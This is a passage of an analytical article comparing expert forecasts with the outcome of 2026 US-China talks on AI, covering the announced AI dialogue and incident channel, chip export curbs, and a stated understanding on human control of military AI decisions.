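Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, was "not that optimistic" about getting beyond a statement of principles. He thought the two countries might each take their own steps and possibly share more information, but were unlikely to take concrete joint steps, such as the working group. He added that progress might need "some accident or crisis". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought a comprehensive agreement was probably not the best place to start, but a narrower agenda could succeed.

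Center's criticism of Chinese diplomacy in the same article explains why talks might fail, but he didn't predict what the summit would produce. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues "Don’t count them out either", and almost any result would fit that forecast.

### What the two governments announced

Officials discussed AI during trade consultations a few days before the leaders met, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese government's statement the next day calls it an AI dialogue.

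ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. They are short, so Altman was right that a text on AI could fit on one page, but neither sets a limit on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, who work at a think tank on security and technology, also say in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The five results that the Center for American Progress had recommended make a useful comparison:

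| Recommended result | In the quoted statements |
|---|---|
| An emergency channel for AI safety | An agreement to set up an incident channel |
| A definition of a genuine security threat | None |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue, with another exchange due by November |
| A joint declaration that alignment research should be public | None |
| A joint statement by the two presidents | Separate statements by the two governments |

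The think tank had proposed these results but not predicted them, and it had warned against expecting a treaty. The two governments accepted the commitments to talk and left out the proposals on what to slow down or share.

The outcome was closer to what the specialists expected than to what Altman hoped for. Jiang was slightly too pessimistic, though, because a promised channel between the two governments is a concrete joint step, even if it falls short of the working group. Sun's suggestion of a narrow agenda was closest to what happened. None of them gave a probability, so we can't score their forecasts.

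Altman's remark is especially hard to score as a forecast. He may have meant only that the text would be easy to write if the leaders wanted a deal, not that they would sign one. He is also a company executive, so his optimism is weak evidence of how well machine-learning researchers forecast diplomacy.

### After the summit

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he described the incident channel as something the governments were still setting up, more than six weeks after they had announced it.

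The White House had said that the next exchange would take place "by November" and China had said "in November". The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, which from the context means 27 November. Officials were again preparing for it within their trade consultations. This report of a confirmed date is not evidence that the governments kept their promise to meet.

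On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times wrote in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi wanted the two countries to make sure that AI "always remains under human control".

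Bessent then said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An arms-control lawyer would want to know which version the presidents meant, because under the narrower one an AI might be free to choose targets once a person had approved the operation.

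No written statement from the meeting included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people. Inspectors couldn't check for human control by counting chips, because the same computer could be used to advise a general or to make decisions in his place.

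The understanding slightly supports Amodei's ranking, in which narrow bans on dangerous uses are the easiest agreements to reach. It doesn't show whether the two governments would accept his speed limit. At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump said America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

#### How much one summit can show

The summit was an easy test for sceptics. The United States and China had never agreed to limit the development of AI, so anyone who assumed nothing would change would have expected no limit this time either. Suppose that someone who understood Chinese diplomacy would have put the chance of no binding limit at 95%, and someone who didn't at 80% (both numbers are invented). A reader who had thought there was a 50% chance that the policy specialists understood Chinese diplomacy should now raise it to only about 54%.

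A journalist also chose which specialists to quote, so their remarks may not represent their profession. Trump had rejected a slowdown before Xi arrived, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Because he wasn't offering limits on AI, the summit couldn't show whether China would have accepted any.
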